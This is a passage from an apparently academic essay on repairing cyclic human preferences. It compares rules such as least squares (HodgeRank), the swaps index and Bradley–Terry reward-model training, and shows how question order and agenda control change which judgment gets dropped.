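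The running example therefore needs a fourth question: which world would people choose if all three were available? Suppose each majority judgment counts as a definite choice. If people choose A from the full set, then they never choose A+ when B is available and never choose B when A is available, so B ranks above A+ and A ranks above B. A and A+ remain unranked, because people choose A+ from that pair but A from the full set. If people choose B from the full set, A and B are unranked instead, and if they choose A+, A+ and B are unranked. In each case, the cycle breaks at the comparison that the chosen world loses. With the actual percentages, though, the method ranks nothing, because some people choose each option in every pair.

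Apesteguia and Ballester (2013), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, do use frequencies. For each choice that conflicts with a proposed ranking, they count the available options that the ranking places above the chosen one. They then pick the ranking with the lowest total and call that total the swaps index. When the choices are all between pairs, the index is simply the number of answers the ranking overrules. Suppose 100 people answer each of the three questions in the running example:

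| Ranking, best first | Judgments reversed | Answers overruled, out of 300 | Rules that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A+ | A+ over A | 105 | Weakest judgment, swaps index |
| B, A+, A | A over B | 125 | None, except as part of the three-way tie |
| B, A, A+ | A+ over A, A over B | 145 | Least squares |
| A+, A, B | B over A+ | 155 | None, except as part of the three-way tie |

The swaps index depends on how often people answer each question as well as on what they answer. If 300 people compare A with A+, while 100 still answer each of the other questions, the ranking A, B, A+ conflicts with 225 answers and the ranking B, A+, A conflicts with 205. The recommended first choice changes from A to B although nobody has changed their mind. Someone assembling a training dataset may decide how many times to ask each question based on cost, without realizing that this also affects which comparison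 is dropped.

Apesteguia and Ballester give an example in which their swaps index and Bernheim and Rangel's method rank two options in opposite orders. Suppose a person chooses x over y in 49% of the data, y over z in another 49%, z over x in 1%, and y from all three in the last 1%. She never chooses x when z is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's method ranks z above x. The swaps index ranks x first and z last because the first two kinds of choice make up 98% of the data.

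The argument for the swaps index is that it can recover a true preference from error-prone choices. A later version of *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* proves that it does so whenever people choose the better of any two options more often than the worse. Many standard models of error meet this condition, including one in which random noise affects the value of each option when people choose. No true ranking could meet the condition in the running example, because the majority would have to be right about all three pairs, and the majority judgments form a cycle.

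### A chain of eleven options

Longer cycles make the differences between the rules much larger. Temkin and the philosopher Stuart Rachels have both used spectrum arguments against transitivity. A typical one begins with a short period of agony and compares it with a slightly milder pain that lasts many times as long, which most people judge to be worse. The same step is repeated until the pain is trivial, like a mosquito bite, in an enormously long life. By transitivity the mosquito bites should be worse than the agony, but nearly everyone thinks the agony is worse.

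Number eleven such pains from 1, the agony, to 11, the mosquito bites. Suppose people judge each pain better than the next with strength m = 0.8, which means that 69% agree at each step. They judge 11 better than 1 with strength L. There are eleven comparisons in one loop, and all other pairs go unasked. Least squares subtracts the loop's average strength from every comparison, so the score difference for each step is

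m − (10m + L)/11 = (m − L)/11.

For the end-to-end judgment, in the direction people gave it, the score difference is 10(L − m)/11.

| | L = 2.0 | L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People who judge 11 better than 1 | 88% | 62% |
| The fitted scores' prediction of that share | 75% | 43% |
| People who agree with each step | 69% | 69% |
| The fitted scores' prediction of that share | 47% | 51% |

When L is 2.0, least squares reverses all ten steps to keep the end-to-end judgment. When L is 0.5, it reverses the end-to-end judgment and keeps the steps, but shrinks each from a clear preference to almost nothing. When L is exactly 0.8, all eleven pains get the same score. The steps keep their direction only if L is smaller than m, however many steps there are, so one end-to-end judgment of strength 0.9 would overturn a thousand steps of strength 0.8. In spectrum arguments the end-to-end judgment is often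 the most confident one, so least squares will tend to reverse the steps.

Dropping the weakest judgment has a different problem. With L at 2.0, the ten steps tie for weakest, and dropping any one of them breaks the loop. Suppose the designer drops the preference for 4 over 5. The ranking from best to worst is then 5 through 11, followed by 1 through 4, so the best and worst pains are neighbours on the spectrum and barely differ. If the scores match the other ten comparisons exactly, they put 5 above 4 by 9.2, which predicts that 99.99% of people will prefer 5, when only 31% do. Nothing about pains 4 and 5 explains why the break should come there.

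Asking people to compare more pairs can change which comparisons a rule drops. Nishimura considers a chain in which people have compared every pair and only the end-to-end judgment goes against the rest. For eleven options that is 55 comparisons. Reversing the fewest judgments now has a unique solution, which is to reverse the end-to-end one. The transitive core keeps the order of the nine middle options and leaves the two ends unranked. With strengths of 0.8 for the pairs that follow the chain and 2.0 for the exception, least squares reverses only three comparisons, the end-to-end one and the first and last steps. In a real spectrum, people would probably start to favour the milder pain well before the two ends, so the extra comparisons would not all agree with the steps. But a designer cannot know this without asking, and in the sparse version the result depended largely on the decision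 to ask about neighbours and ends.

Missing comparisons also make a cycle harder to find. An auditor who checks only triples will miss the cycle in the sparse chain, because no three options there have all been compared with one another. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options in which the comparisons add up correctly around every triangle but not around the outer loop. They distinguish this long-range inconsistency from local inconsistency, which appears within triangles. When most of the inconsistency is local, a ranking can be wrong about the order of options ranked close together and still be reliable about options ranked far apart.

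### Ties and losses in larger sets

niplav applied two rules to large collections of preference graphs to see how these problems grow with the number of options. The first, EGEDmin, turns a graph into a complete ranking by adding and removing as few arrows as possible. This is equivalent to removing a minimum feedback arc set and then filling in the missing comparisons. The second, HodgeResolve, applies HodgeRank and gives every arrow the same strength.

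Finding a repair with the fewest changes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Dean and Martin's lowest-cost rule has the same difficulty, and they mention that earlier methods could not handle a dataset of only 50 choices. They handle larger datasets by translating the problem into a form that standard optimization software solves well in practice. Least squares needs only ordinary linear algebra, so it is much easier to use on a large preference dataset.

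There is usually more than one way to repair a preference graph with the fewest changes. niplav generated every possible graph with up to five options and counted the equally good repairs. The average was 2.6 for three options and 9.4 for five. Only 28% of the graphs with three options had a single best repair, and only about 10% of those with five. These figures overstate the effect of cycles, because the graphs also include pairs with no comparison and pairs with arrows both ways. For example, a graph of five options with no arrows has no cycle, but it counts as having 120 equally good repairs, one for every possible ranking. If people compare all three pairs of three options and never call two equal, there are eight possible patterns. Six are already rankings, which count as one repair each, and the other two are cycles with three repairs each, so the average is 1.5.

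Breaking a cycle can leave clear preferences between groups of options intact. Jiang and colleagues imagine diners whose preferences cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, though nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. niplav proves that the fewest-changes rule always preserves this kind of dominance, in which every member of one group beats every option outside it. HodgeResolve is conjectured to preserve it too, and did so for every graph of up to five options and for random samples of graphs with up to thirteen.

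The conjecture applies only when all arrows count equally. When they are weighted by strength, least squares can fail to rank first an option that beats every other, even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 95% prefer Y to Z. The order X, Y, Z agrees with every majority. Least squares scores them 0.27, 0.85 and −1.12, which puts Y first because its large win against Z counts for more than its narrow loss to X.

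Consistency within smaller groups of options is harder to preserve. A person may have consistent preferences among fruits and among cheeses but inconsistent preferences about food as a whole, and she would presumably want a repair to leave her ranking of fruits unchanged. niplav looked at every consistent group of options that would become inconsistent if any other option were added. HodgeResolve preserved all such groups in 87.5% of graphs with five options, but in only 32.6% of a random sample of graphs with ten. Both figures overstate how well it does, because a preference counts as preserved even if the repair turns it into a tie. For example, HodgeResolve passes this test on a simple cycle of three options by scoring them all equally, which drops every comparison.

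A rule could instead return several rankings, so that at least one of them preserves each consistent group. niplav proves that this can require a very large number of rankings. The proof stacks k separate cycles of three options, so that every option in a higher cycle beats every option in a lower one. Each largest consistent group contains one arrow from each cycle, which makes 3ᵏ groups. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows in a cycle, so it preserves at most 2ᵏ groups. At least (3/2)ᵏ rankings are therefore needed, which means at least 58 for 30 options and more than 3,300 for 60. Returning all of them would preserve every group, but an AI system with one objective can use only one ranking.

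HodgeRank also has two weaknesses. An evaluator can sometimes pull the result towards her own ranking by misreporting her ratings. And if the set of options changes twice, repairing the preferences after each change can give a different result from repairing them once at the end. The options might change, for instance, because a better scientific theory replaces "land animals" with finer categories.

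### When the judgments are considered ones

Most arguments for these rules assume that a true ranking exists and that errors have obscured it. Nishimura explicitly assumes that the person has a complete and transitive preference, which her choices sometimes misrepresent. The swaps index recovers a true preference if errors are in the minority. Least squares makes sense if each measured strength is a true score difference plus noise. These arguments don't apply to someone who has thought about A, A+ and B and stands by all three judgments, because there is no true ranking to recover.

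A designer who uses axioms to choose a rule still has to decide which axioms to accept, because sets that look sensible can lead to different results. Nishimura proves that the transitive core is the only rule that satisfies six reasonable conditions, and Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index is the only index that satisfies seven other conditions. The transitive core gives no ranking of the three worlds, while the swaps index ranks A first.

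One of Nishimura's conditions is that the result not depend on the options' names. If we ignore the strengths of the judgments, renaming A as A+, A+ as B and B as A leaves the cycle in the running example unchanged, so a rule that meets this condition must return a result that the renaming also leaves unchanged. Any strict ranking would change. The rule can therefore treat the three worlds as equal, leave them unranked or list all three minimal repairs, but it cannot choose one repair without information beyond the pattern of the judgments.

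The percentages, though the obvious basis for choosing which comparison to drop, measure how many people agree with a judgment or how reliably one person repeats it, not how much the judgment matters. Someone might be unsure whether extra good lives make the world better, yet think that it matters a great deal if they do. Choosing by the percentages also conflicts with Parfit's view. He finds A over B the easiest judgment to deny, and denying it gives the ranking B, A+, A.

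Bernheim and Rangel have a stronger argument because they do not assume that choices reveal a hidden preference. They argue that choices deserve respect because they are choices, and they prove that their method makes the finest distinctions possible without overruling any choice. This reasoning applies to considered judgments as well as mistaken ones. But their method can respect every choice only because it leaves some comparisons unresolved, and a single objective has to resolve them all. If people pick A from the full set, the method ranks A above B and B above A+, but does not rank A against A+. Any scores that reproduce the first two rankings must also put A above A+, which overrules people's choice of A+ when they were offered only those two.

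A rule should arguably also change as little as possible, because reversing two considered judgments when one would do is hard to defend to the person who holds them. This counts against least squares in the running example, and even more in the chain with ten reversed steps. Minimizing change still leaves three rankings tied, and the result depends on how one measures change. In the earlier draft *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav asks whether adding a preference changes a person's views more than removing one does, and leaves the question open.

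Dean and Martin's rule at least makes this kind of decision visible, because someone has to write down a penalty for ignoring each judgment. A designer could start with the log-odds and then raise the penalty for reversals that would do more harm if a system acted on them. In the running example, using the log-odds alone, the rule drops the preference for A+ over A and puts A first. If the designer raises the penalty for reversing that judgment to slightly more than twice its log-odds, the rule instead drops the preference for A over B and puts B first.

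## How reward-model training drops comparisons

Most people who build AI systems collect human comparisons, train a reward model on them and use its scores as the objective, without explicitly choosing a rule for breaking preference cycles. If the comparisons contain a cycle, training still gives every option one score, so it drops at least one comparison without recording which. Which comparisons it drops depends on how often people compared each pair, which other options they saw, how engineers recorded disagreement and what the reward model can represent.

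### The Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model, where score differences are log-odds, the probability that people choose option x over option y is

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and r(x) is the score of x. A lead of 2, for example, predicts that 88% of people will choose the higher-scored option. The training data are single choices, each with a winner and a loser. Training looks for the scores that minimize the loss

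L = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where the sum runs over all the recorded choices. A choice adds 0.13 to the loss if the winner scores 2 higher than the loser, 0.69 if they tie and 2.13 if the winner scores 2 lower.

Some engineers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on the comparisons. DPO uses the same loss but calculates each response's score from how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began. Cycles cause the same problem for these implied scores as for a reward model's explicit ones.

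### Rarely compared pairs

Suppose a share p of people prefer x to y, and the scores predict a share q. Compared with a perfect prediction, each answer then adds an average extra loss of

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from the true one. It is zero when q equals p. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus the average of D over all pairs, weighted by how often people compared each pair. Training therefore finds the closest consistent scores by this weighted average, in which errors on rarely compared pairs add little to the loss.

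At the minimum of the training loss, the number of wins that the scores predict for each option equals the number it actually had. With only three options, if the scores predict too many wins for B against A, they must predict too few for B against A+, by the same number. The same holds for the other two worlds. So the error on each pair, multiplied by the number of times people compared that pair, is the same for all three pairs in the cycle. A pair that people compare half as often as another has twice as large an error in percentage points.

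In the running example, leaving out a different pair puts a different world first:

| Comparisons collected | Ranking, best first | Judgments reversed | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except A+ with B | A+, A, B | B over A+ | 22% | 85% |
| All except A with B | B, A+, A | A over B | 11% | 70% |
| All except A with A+ | A, B, A+ | A+ over A | 7% | 60% |
| All three, equally often | B, A, A+ | A+ over A | 38% | 60% |
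| | | A over B | 48% | 70% |

In the first three cases, the scores fit the collected comparisons perfectly, so the training loss doesn't reveal the problem. Testing the model on new answers about the same two pairs wouldn't reveal it either. The only way to find it is to ask about the missing pair.

When people compare all three pairs equally often, B scores 0.068 above A, and A scores 0.477 above A+. Every prediction is wrong by 21.7 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the 60% and 70% judgments but not the 85% one. B's lead is fragile. If people compare A with B 12.5% more often than they compare each of the other pairs, A and B tie, and if they do so more often still, A comes first. (The order of the questions makes no difference to this calculation, because the loss adds up all the answers at once, but it can matter in other ways.)

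Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two sets of artificial preferences over 16 items. They generated one set from known scores and altered the other so that no scores could fit it exactly, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the consistent preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the inconsistent ones. The learned scores approached the same best fit in both cases, but that fit cannot reproduce the inconsistent preferences.

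The way engineers build a dataset can also guarantee that it contains no cycles. Suppose they take winning responses from a good generator and losing responses, independently, from a bad one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, with

r(x) = log(how often x appears as a winner / how often x appears as a loser).

The log-odds around every loop add up to zero, whatever people would say if asked to compare the responses. A perfect fit to such data is not evidence that human preferences are consistent.

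*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measures how far real votes depart from a single scale, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares, while chance alone would produce about 2.5%. Only 0.8% of simulations without real cycles reached 4.2%. So the votes contain some real inconsistency, though far less than the 76% in the running example. This inconsistency may come from pooling many voters and prompts.

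Xing also proves that when preferences are weak, Bradley–Terry training gives nearly the same scores as least squares weighted by how often people compared each pair. The preferences in the running example are not especially weak, but the two methods still agree on the ranking B, A, A+. Engineers who use Bradley–Terry training may therefore be using something close to HodgeRank without knowing it.

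### Borda scores

The ranking is easier to describe when engineers draw both options in each comparison independently from the same distribution. Let z be a random draw from that distribution, and let P(x, z) be the share of people who prefer x to z. If we raise r(x) slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to

E[σ(r(x) − r(z))] − E[P(x, z)],

where E is the average over z. The second term is the *Borda score* of x, its average chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. At the minimum the rate is zero, so

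Borda(x) = E[σ(r(x) − r(z))].

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every option, so the option with the higher Borda score gets the higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to AI training, traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. The result assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any option any score, and a training loss that reaches its minimum at finite scores. The last assumption fails if everyone always prefers one option, because that option's score would keep rising forever.

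In the running example, B wins 57.5% of its comparisons with the other two worlds, A wins 55% and A+ wins 37.5%. The preference for A over B is dropped because A's 40-point lead in their direct comparison (70% to 30%) is smaller than B's 45-point advantage against A+ (85% to 40%). With a hundred equally common options, the direct comparison would be only one of the 99 that count towards each world's average, so the other comparisons could easily outweigh even a strong preference between the two best options.

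Borda scores thus favour options that do well against most alternatives, especially those that win by large margins. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. A response that some people love and others hate tends to lose to such a compromise, even if a majority prefers the divisive response in a direct comparison. Critics object that Borda's rule therefore rewards blandness.

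Large margins may also reflect how easy a difference is to notice. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as the true difference in value multiplied by the attention people pay to it. In one example, three responses have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that the second is better than the third, but the advantages of the first are harder to spot. The log-odds are 0.4 for the first over each of the others and 2 for the second over the third, so the majority is right about every pair. Training still ranks the second response first. Like least squares, it can therefore drop a correct judgment even without a cycle. In the running example, the 85% preference for B over A+ might partly reflect how visible the inequality in A+ is, but the percentages alone are not enough to tell.

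### Near-duplicates and majority votes

Adding an option can change the order of the others because a Borda score is an average over the options people happened to see. Suppose B′ is the same as B but with one person fewer, and people are indifferent between B and B′ and compare B′ with A and A+ just as they compare B. If all four worlds are equally common, A now beats two worlds 70% of the time instead of one. A wins 60% of its comparisons overall, B and B′ each win 55%, and A+ wins 30%. A now ranks first instead of B, although B′ adds almost no information about what people value.

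Language models often produce near-duplicates because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which treats every possible response as a point in a space and gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. Each response in the dataset gets a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, and each comparison is weighted by the product of its two responses' weights. If B and B′ together have one third of the space, and A and A+ have a third each, B returns to first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with these weights and a small penalty on large scores, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the scores if people judge similar responses similarly. But someone still has to define the distance between responses. For the three worlds, that means deciding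 how different a larger population is from an unequal one, which is close to the moral question itself.

Engineers often simplify the data before training by replacing the split of opinions on each pair with the majority vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that this leads to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. This happens because every percentage becomes 100% or 0%, so an option's average win rate is the share of contests it wins.

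When there is no cycle, training on majority labels preserves the results of narrow majorities. In Xing's example, the first response wins both of its contests and comes first. Its score would grow without limit, so training needs a penalty or an early stop. But in the running example, each world wins one contest and loses one, so all three tie. An 85% majority and a 60% majority produce the same label, so the margins that could have broken the tie are lost before training begins.

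### When training reverses a unanimous judgment

The results above assume that any option can have any score. A real reward model calculates its scores from features of the response, so changing one score changes others too. In the simplest design, the score is a weighted sum of features that a language model has already learned, and engineers train only the weights. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that training such a linear reward model can rank one response above another that everyone prefers.

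Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem with an example that needs only one person. Here is a version with numbers:

| Option | Features | Person's value | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.100 | about 1 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

The person gives the first feature a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1, so she ranks the options a, c, b. Training can set the weights to any two numbers whose squares add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from both other options almost entirely in the first feature. Training therefore lowers the loss most by putting nearly all the weight on that feature, and the best weights are about 1 and 0.004. These weights wrongly rank b above c, but b and c are so similar that the error adds almost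 nothing to the loss.

Training does not normally fix the total size of the weights, but disagreement between people can limit it. If people disagree about a feature, a large weight on it heavily penalizes the answers of one side. Training then puts the limited weight on differences that are common or large, so the reward model can fail to reflect a unanimous judgment about a small, uncommon difference.

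Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. This matches Constitutional AI, a method in which a list of principles guides the comparisons. A response could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. Three principles are more likely to agree perfectly than thousands of people are, so this failure matters more when the voters are principles.

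Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters are bounded. Their proofs use two groups of voters, one twice as large as the other, who disagree about every pair of options except one. The two options in that pair have almost identical features. The proofs place the other options so that the disputed comparisons make the reward change in the wrong direction near this pair. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models.

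Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Each comparison has a direction (which features differ and in what proportion) and a length (by how much). For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training respects every unanimous judgment if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, provided at least two voters differ. Engineers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Even then, training can reverse a majority judgment when some linear reward would satisfy every majority judgment. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a defect. If two groups want different weights, following the majority means switching completely from one group's weights to the other's once the second group's share passes 50%, when a compromise might be better.

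*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead adds the unanimous and majority judgments to the training problem as constraints. A linear reward may be unable to meet them all, so the method also adds a correction to each option's score and keeps the total correction as small as possible. These corrections exist only for options in the dataset, so they cannot help with new responses. A second version therefore also penalizes mistakes by the linear part, which engineers can then use alone.

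They tested this second version on a dataset in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial combined 500 groups. Linear Bradley–Terry training reversed 17.51% of the judgments overall and 2.24% of the unanimous ones. The new method reversed 1.39% overall and 0.44% of the unanimous ones. These figures measure how well each reward fits the judgments in the data, not how well it predicts new ones.

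They also leave out any majority judgments that the method discarded beforehand to break cycles. Nasipuri and colleagues remove a feedback arc set, as in the fewest-reversals rule, that contains no unanimous judgments. To find one quickly, they suggest sorting the options by how many majority contests each one loses, optionally weighting each loss by the size of the majority. This protects unanimous judgments, which never need to be dropped, but a repair rule is still needed to choose which judgments in a cycle to drop.

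### What a coarse representation hides

A reward model can distinguish two responses only if its internal representation of them differs. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show how this affects cycles. For each pair, let p be the true share of people who prefer the first response, and q the share that the reward predicts. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the model. The extra loss splits exactly into two parts:

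extra loss = E[D(p, p̃)] + E[D(p̃, q)].

The first part, the *embedding loss*, comes from merging responses that people can tell apart. The second, the *agreement cost*, comes from scores that don't match people's preferences between responses the model keeps distinct. Even the best scores leave some agreement cost if those preferences contain a cycle.

Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. A model given only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third. The first beats the second two thirds of the time and the third loses to it just as often, so the model is trained on what looks like an even split. No cycle remains, and all of the extra loss is embedding loss. A model given both features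 can distinguish all three responses, so its embedding loss is zero. But the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.08, and all of the extra loss is agreement cost.

However, the best scores for both models are a three-way tie, with an extra loss of about 0.057 per comparison. The coarse model drops as many judgments as the fine one, and the second feature only makes the cycle visible.

In the running example, the choice of what to represent can also decide which world comes first. Suppose the reward model sees only one fact about each world, and people compare all three pairs equally often:

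| What the model sees | Worlds it merges | Result | Judgment it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | A+ and B | A first, the others tied | A over B |
| Whether there is inequality | A and B | A and B tied, A+ last | B over A+ |
| How well off the best-off people are | A and A+ | B first, the others tied | B over A+ |

Under each representation, the model can distinguish only two options, so it cannot detect a cycle. Each one turns one judgment into a tie and reverses another. The first merges A+ with B, which loses the 85% judgment, the strongest of the three. Engineers seldom choose a representation this deliberately, but a pretrained language model can merge responses in the same way if its features don't capture a difference that people care about.

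Dong and colleagues measured both parts of the loss on three public datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot conversations. They represented the items with pretrained text encoders and varied the number of dimensions. On all three, adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. For Jester and Sushi, the comparisons come from each person's own ratings or rankings, so any cycles in those results come from pooling people's preferences.

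Dong and colleagues conclude that a representation can be too coarse or too detailed, and that the best size depends on the dataset. The measured rise in agreement cost supports their claim that detail exposes cycles, but it is weaker evidence that detail makes the reward worse. If a finer representation keeps everything in the coarser one, the reward can ignore the added detail, so the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise. A higher total must then come from fitting the scores imperfectly. That may be a problem in practice, but better training could fix it without hiding any differences between responses.

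A low agreement cost can therefore mean either that people's preferences are consistent or that the model has merged the responses they disagree about. To tell which, an auditor should look for cycles in the comparisons of the original responses, before the reward model merges any of them.

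## How the order of questions changes the result

An auditor can find a cycle only if people have compared every pair in it. Some procedures end before that point, and others reject any answer that contradicts earlier ones. Either way, the order of the questions determines which comparison the objective leaves out, even if no one changes their mind.

### Two procedures, three winners

In pairwise elimination, a person compares two options, then compares the one she prefers with the next option, and so on until one is left. Suppose she always makes the judgments in the running example, preferring A+ to A, B to A+, and A to B.

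| First pair | First winner | Enters last | Final winner | Pair never compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | A+ | B | B | A and B |
| A+ and B | B | A | A | A and A+ |
| A and B | A | A+ | A+ | A+ and B |

When someone's preferences among three options form a cycle, each option beats one rival and loses to the other. If they compare two options and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, because the first comparison eliminated the only option that beats it. They never compare the third option with the eliminated one, so their answers don't reveal the cycle.

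Entering last is still a large advantage if a different person answers each question and the answers split as in the running example. A+ wins 9% of the time when it is in the first pair and 46.5% when it enters last. B's win rate rises from 25.5% to 63%, and A's from 28% to 65.5%.

The trick works on a loop of any length. In the chain of eleven pains, where people judge each pain better than the next and 11 better than 1, a questioner can start by comparing 4 with 3, then bring in 2, 1, 11, 10 and so on down to 5. Each new pain beats the previous winner, so 5 is the final winner. The ten questions include every comparison in the loop except 4 with 5, which 5 would have lost.

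*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) studies a procedure in which a person considers statements one by one and accepts each one she is inclined to accept, unless it contradicts what she has already accepted. If she first accepts that A+ is better than A and that B is better than A+, transitivity puts B above A, so she has to give up her preference for A over B. Her ranking is then B, A+, A. If the question about A+ and A comes last, the ranking is A, B, A+, and if the question about B and A+ comes last, it is A+, A, B. In each case she gives up the judgment she considers last, so again any of the three worlds can come first.

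List proves that taking questions in different orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a statement if and only if some of the statements a person is inclined to accept imply it while others imply its negation. His example is a man who thinks that young people should be free to plan their lives, and that this rules out compulsory national service. The man also thinks that national service reduces crime, and that this would justify it. He ends up against national service if he starts from freedom and in favour if he starts from crime, and each step is valid either way.

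A person could also consider transitivity itself first or last. If she considers it last, she keeps all three judgments about A, A+ and B and rejects transitivity instead. A designer who needs a single score has already accepted transitivity before considering those judgments.

Giving priority to earlier decisions makes sense in some settings, such as courts that follow precedent or governments that lose credibility by going back on a commitment. Being asked first in a questionnaire rarely gives an answer that kind of authority. The opposite rule keeps the newest judgment and has the person revise older ones, but it needs another rule to decide which older answer to give up.

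### Plott's condition

In 1973 the economist Charles Plott stated what it takes for the order not to matter. Write C(S) for whatever a person chooses from a set of options S. Her choices are *path independent* if, for any two sets S and T,

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

If she splits the options into two groups, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners, she gets the same result as if she had chosen from all the options at once.

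Cyclic judgments make this impossible. If she starts with A and A+, she chooses A+, and then B over A+, so her choice from all three must be B. But if she starts with A+ and B, she chooses B, and then A over B, so her choice from all three must be A.

However, a rule can be path independent without relying on a single ranking. Suppose three evaluators rank the worlds, one by total wellbeing, one by average wellbeing and one by what happens to the original people. At every stage, they keep any world that at least one of them ranks first. This rule is path independent because an evaluator's overall favourite also comes first in any smaller group that contains it, so it survives every round. But each evaluator has a different favourite, so the rule avoids order effects by returning all three worlds instead of choosing between them.

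### Controlling an agenda

Someone who sets the order of questions can pick the winner when three options form a cycle. With more options, that person can have much more control over the result. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) considers committees that vote on policies differing in at least two ways, such as spending on schools and spending on defence. Each policy is a point on a map, and each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal point. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) restates McKelvey's result that a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other unless some policy is unbeaten, which almost never happens. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to much more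 general preferences.

In a hypothetical example, three voters have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 100, and the current policy is at the centre.

| Policy | Distance from voter 1 | From voter 2 | From voter 3 | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 58 | 58 | 58 | |
| First proposal | 58 | 58 | 115 | 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 58 | 153 | 115 | 1 and 3 |
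| Third proposal | 208 | 153 | 115 | 2 and 3 |

Each proposal is much further from one voter's ideal than the policy it replaces, but slightly closer to the ideals of the two voters who support it. The improvement is too small to show in the rounded figures. After three votes, the policy is at least about twice as far from every voter's ideal as it was at the start, and all three would vote to return to the original policy.

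This kind of control depends on several assumptions. The agenda-setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to propose any number of policies, however different, in any order. Voters must vote sincerely each time, without thinking ahead, and must support a proposal even if it is barely better for them. Feld and colleagues show that control shrinks quickly when the agenda-setter's freedom is limited. For example, British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo to a vote last, so only a policy that beats it directly can replace it.

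The positions of the voters' ideal points also limit how far the order of votes can move the policy. A median line has at most half of the ideal points on either side, and the *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If its radius is r, a policy always beats any other that is more than 2r further from the yolk's centre, so each vote can move the policy outwards by at most 2r. In the triangle, r is about 29, and three votes moved the policy 153 from the centre. If r were 1, moving it that far would take at least 77 votes.

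Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, extend this reasoning to one person. They suppose that she decides by an internal majority among several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, much as Thoma's tenant picks whichever apartment is better on two counts out of three. She has a counterpart to the yolk, and the same limit applies, so she always prefers an option that is more than 2r closer to her centre. Feld and Grofman expect r to be small for most people, which would confine their cycles to options about equally far from the centre.

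McKelvey's theorem needs a continuous space of policies, but the running example has only three worlds, so no order of questions can make anything else win. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to someone whose values shift with the comparison, as in Temkin's account, because she has no fixed ideal points. Its assumption that whoever sets the order knows the preferences involved may suit a learning system better than a committee chair, since the system may have a detailed model of how one person answers. The chain of comparisons still depends on very slight preferences, which people report unreliably. If she answers near-ties at random, three planned steps will all succeed only one time in eight. She can also protect herself by comparing the final option directly with the one she started from, if the procedure allows it.

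### The self-torturer

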